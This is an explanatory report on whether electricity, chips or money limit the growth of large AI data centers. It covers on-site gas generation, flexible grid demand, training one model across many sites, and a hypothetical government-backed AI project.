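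### The case that developers can buy their way out

Ostrovsky, who also writes for Epoch AI, thinks American power supply will "probably" keep up. Ostrovsky argues that US generation has barely grown for decades mostly because demand hasn't grown. Electricity prices have stayed roughly flat since the early 2000s after inflation, and they should have risen if the country had been unable to build power plants.

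Electricity costs little compared with chips, so companies that can afford the chips can also afford expensive power. They can buy gas turbines, as xAI did when it opened a 140 MW data center in 122 days. Solar power with batteries could add more, and data centers could use the grid's spare capacity by reducing their demand at peak times. If no single place can supply 10 GW, a developer can connect several smaller sites with fiber.

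The first step is weak evidence, because prices stayed flat during decades of flat demand, and supply may not grow as easily once demand rises quickly. In PJM, much higher capacity prices have so far brought in little new supply. A better precedent is the period from 2001 to 2005, when power companies built more than 220 GW of gas plants, according to CSIS, or about 44 GW a year. That is more than twice the rate at which the United States now adds firm capacity, although turbine makers then had factories for a much larger market.

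The argument about cost is much stronger, and events since 2025 support it. In October 2025 Epoch AI wrote in *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* that it knew of no AI data center planned with more than a gigawatt of off-grid generation. That month OpenAI and Oracle ordered the 2.3 GW plant for Shackelford County. A year later, developers had announced over 115 GW of on-site gas generation, though only a small part of it was running.

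SemiAnalysis agrees with Epoch AI on this point. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect on-site power to supply well over half of new American data centers from 2028, and write that the turbine shortage proved "far easier" to get around than many feared. Requested dates for on-site power cluster around 2027–28, while dates for grid power often slip toward 2030.

AI companies have also made on-site power cheaper by accepting more interruptions. Meta aims for only 99% availability at many of its newest AI data centers, which have no backup generators. Such generators can cost about $1 million per megawatt. An operator that promised customers 99.999% availability would need far more spare engines.

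The two camps therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. CSIS is right that a developer can't count on a gigawatt from the grid in 2027, and Epoch AI is right that a rich developer has other ways to get one. Epoch AI's 2024 report included both ideas, ranking power as the first limit but adding that a company willing to pay for new power stations could get much more power if it planned three to five years ahead.

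### Cutting demand for a few hours a year

Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) takes a third position, that the United States has enough electricity but can't get it to the data centers. Utilities build for peak demand on the hottest afternoons and coldest mornings, so much of their equipment is idle the rest of the time.

In February 2025 Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated how many large customers could use that idle capacity if they cut their demand at peak times. They took each region's past hourly demand, added a constant new load, and assumed that the grid could always supply as much as it had at its past peak. The new customers had to cut back whenever the total exceeded that peak.

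Suppose a region's demand peaks at 100 GW and exceeds 90 GW for 100 hours a year, by 5 GW on average. It could take on 10 GW of data centers if they gave up the following share of their electricity:

(5 GW × 100 hours) ÷ (10 GW × 8,760 hours) ≈ 0.6%

The Duke team found room for 76 GW nationwide if the new customers gave up 0.25% of their electricity, equivalent to switching off completely for 22 hours a year. At 0.5%, the total rises to about 100 GW, according to CFR's *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out* (2025). In that case, data centers would reduce their power by a quarter on average, for about two hours at a time and fewer than 200 hours a year. Goldman Sachs' *Bridging the Gap* gives the full range as 76–126 GW.

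Losing 0.25% of a gigawatt site's output would cost an AI developer about $19 million a year, while waiting a month for power would cost about $630 million. The developer could even keep its chips running on batteries. Covering a quarter of a gigawatt for two hours takes 0.5 GWh of batteries, which would cost about $100 million at $200 per kilowatt-hour. Hyperdimensional's *Out of Thin Air* says users might notice slower AI services on a very hot day, but argues that this is a tradeoff well worth making.

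The estimate is best read as an upper limit. It treats each region as a single pool of power and doesn't account for whether the lines to a particular data center have spare capacity. It also assumes that every plant that ran at the past peak could run at other times, but operators shut plants for repairs in spring and fall, and some plants built for peak hours have air permits that limit how long they can run. A new data center may still need a substation and transformers, even if its operator is willing to switch it off.

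Rules are another obstacle. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* says that planners assume every data center will draw full power when the grid is most strained, and that no framework rewards large customers for cutting back when power is scarce. SemiAnalysis thinks flexible demand could release tens of gigawatts but doubts that many data centers will offer it soon. Varun Sivaram, who wrote CFR's article, is more optimistic, but he runs Emerald AI, which sells software for making data centers' demand flexible.

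Texas has since created the kind of arrangement CSIS wanted. Under rules that took effect in July 2026, a data center there can connect at its full size if ERCOT can reduce its demand in real time. For example, until the utility builds more lines, a 150 MW site might have to drop to 100 MW when a line is overloaded. PJM's new interruptible service is similar. If these services work at gigawatt sites, part of Duke's 76 GW could become available within a few years. If not, developers will mostly have to generate their own power.

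### Training one model at many sites

A developer could also combine many small power supplies instead of finding one large one. Epoch AI designed a 10 GW training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, each beside a gas plant with 300–800 MW of spare capacity. About 4,800 km of fiber would connect them in a ring.

Each site would hold a full copy of the model, process part of each batch of training data, and calculate how the model should change. The sites would combine their results before starting the next batch, so the network has to be fast enough that the chips spend little time waiting.

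Epoch AI tested the design on a model with 72 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Finishing in 100 days would require a new batch every 4.8 seconds. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 km through fiber. If each parameter takes 16 bits and each link carries 6 petabits (6 × 10¹⁵ bits) a second, exchanging the results takes:

72 × 10¹² × 16 bits ÷ (6 × 10¹⁵ bits per second) + 0.024 seconds ≈ 0.22 seconds

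That is less than 5% of the time per batch, so the run would take at most five extra days. The link would have 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable, but the fiber and switches for the whole network would cost about $410 million, compared with around $240 billion for the buildings and servers.

Splitting training across sites has already worked in part. Google has trained models across several nearby campuses, and Nvidia trained a smaller model across two data centers 1,000 km apart. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes a simpler version with ten sites of about a gigawatt each, which is closer to what companies are building.

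The electricity supply is the more doubtful part of the 23-site plan. The largest plant on the list, Rock Springs in Maryland, produces only 2% of what it could in a year because it runs only when the region is short of power. A data center using that plant would have to switch off at those times. If all 23 sites lost 22 hours a year, each at a different time, the training run would be missing one site for a total of 506 hours, or three weeks. The other sites could continue with smaller batches, but only if the software were designed for it.

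If a developer spread its training across 23 sites, no single utility could stop the project. Utilities are also more willing to supply 400 MW than 10 GW, because they can find another customer for the smaller amount if the first one leaves. But the developer would need 23 sets of local approvals and air permits, plus permission to lay fiber across several states. Epoch AI expects companies to build the largest single sites they can and spread their training only when they run out of better options.

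### Chips, money and buildings

CSIS's *The AI Power Surge* models power, hardware and financing as possible limits. The IEA's November outlook lists slow grid connections as well as shortages of memory and chip packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory. In 2024, Epoch AI named memory and packaging as the main limits on chip production.

China has plenty of power but not enough advanced chips, which limits its computing capacity. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, which has the most of any data center in the world, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. New Carlisle uses slightly more power than Colossus 2 but has less computing capacity, so better chips can make up for a smaller power supply.

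Money may be the tighter limit for very fast growth. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, the 84 GW of new data centers that SemiAnalysis expects in 2030 would cost:

84 GW × $38 billion ≈ $3.2 trillion

That is about a tenth of the American economy's annual output. A single developer would need $380 billion to add 10 GW in a year, slightly more than the big cloud companies together invested in 2025 (about $370 billion), according to EPRI.

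Buildings are rarely the slowest part of a site that depends on the grid. Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build gigawatt-scale data centers in two years or less, but according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, a new combined-cycle plant takes four to six years from planning to operation. On-site engines, as at Shackelford County, largely eliminate this difference.

Electricity is therefore the tightest limit through at least 2028 for a developer that insists on grid power. If a developer is willing to generate its own, the evidence suggests that chips and money are similarly important limits, and that money is the main one at 10 GW a year.

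### A national project with full government backing

A government could lift some of these limits by giving one project priority. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) assumed that the United States would combine its companies' chips and spend 0.8% of its economy on AI, or about $244 billion a year, the same share it spent on the Apollo program at its peak.

They calculated that by the end of 2027 such a project could have the computing power of 27 million Nvidia H100 chips and use it for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ calculations. Epoch AI had previously expected a run of that size around 2030. Allowing for better chips, they estimated that the project would need 7.4 GW of power.

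Berg and Ho assumed the hardest case, with all the power in one place. They noted that power companies already planned to open 8.8 GW of new gas plants in 2027. The government could get equipment sooner by using the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its orders ahead of other customers'. It could also take power from existing plants near a large site such as Abilene. Raising that site from its planned 3.4 GW to 7.4 GW would take only 2–3% of Texas's generating capacity.

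Even with the legal power to take electricity, moving several gigawatts to one site could require transmission lines that take years to build, because new gas plants are scattered around the country. Berg and Ho's estimate of $8 billion for the power plants now looks too low. At $2,450–3,000 per kilowatt, the plants would cost $18–22 billion, though that is still less than a tenth of one year's budget.

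The project would be much easier if it used many sites. The United States probably had about 15 GW of AI capacity by the end of 2025, twice what the project needed. Combining existing computers would give the government a large lead without any new power plants. Berg and Ho estimate that this alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power.

They conclude that chips would limit the project before power did. A war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, could give the government a reason to start such a project and also cut off its supply of chips. Even with enough chips, the project would need time for smaller test runs before it could risk a full-size run.
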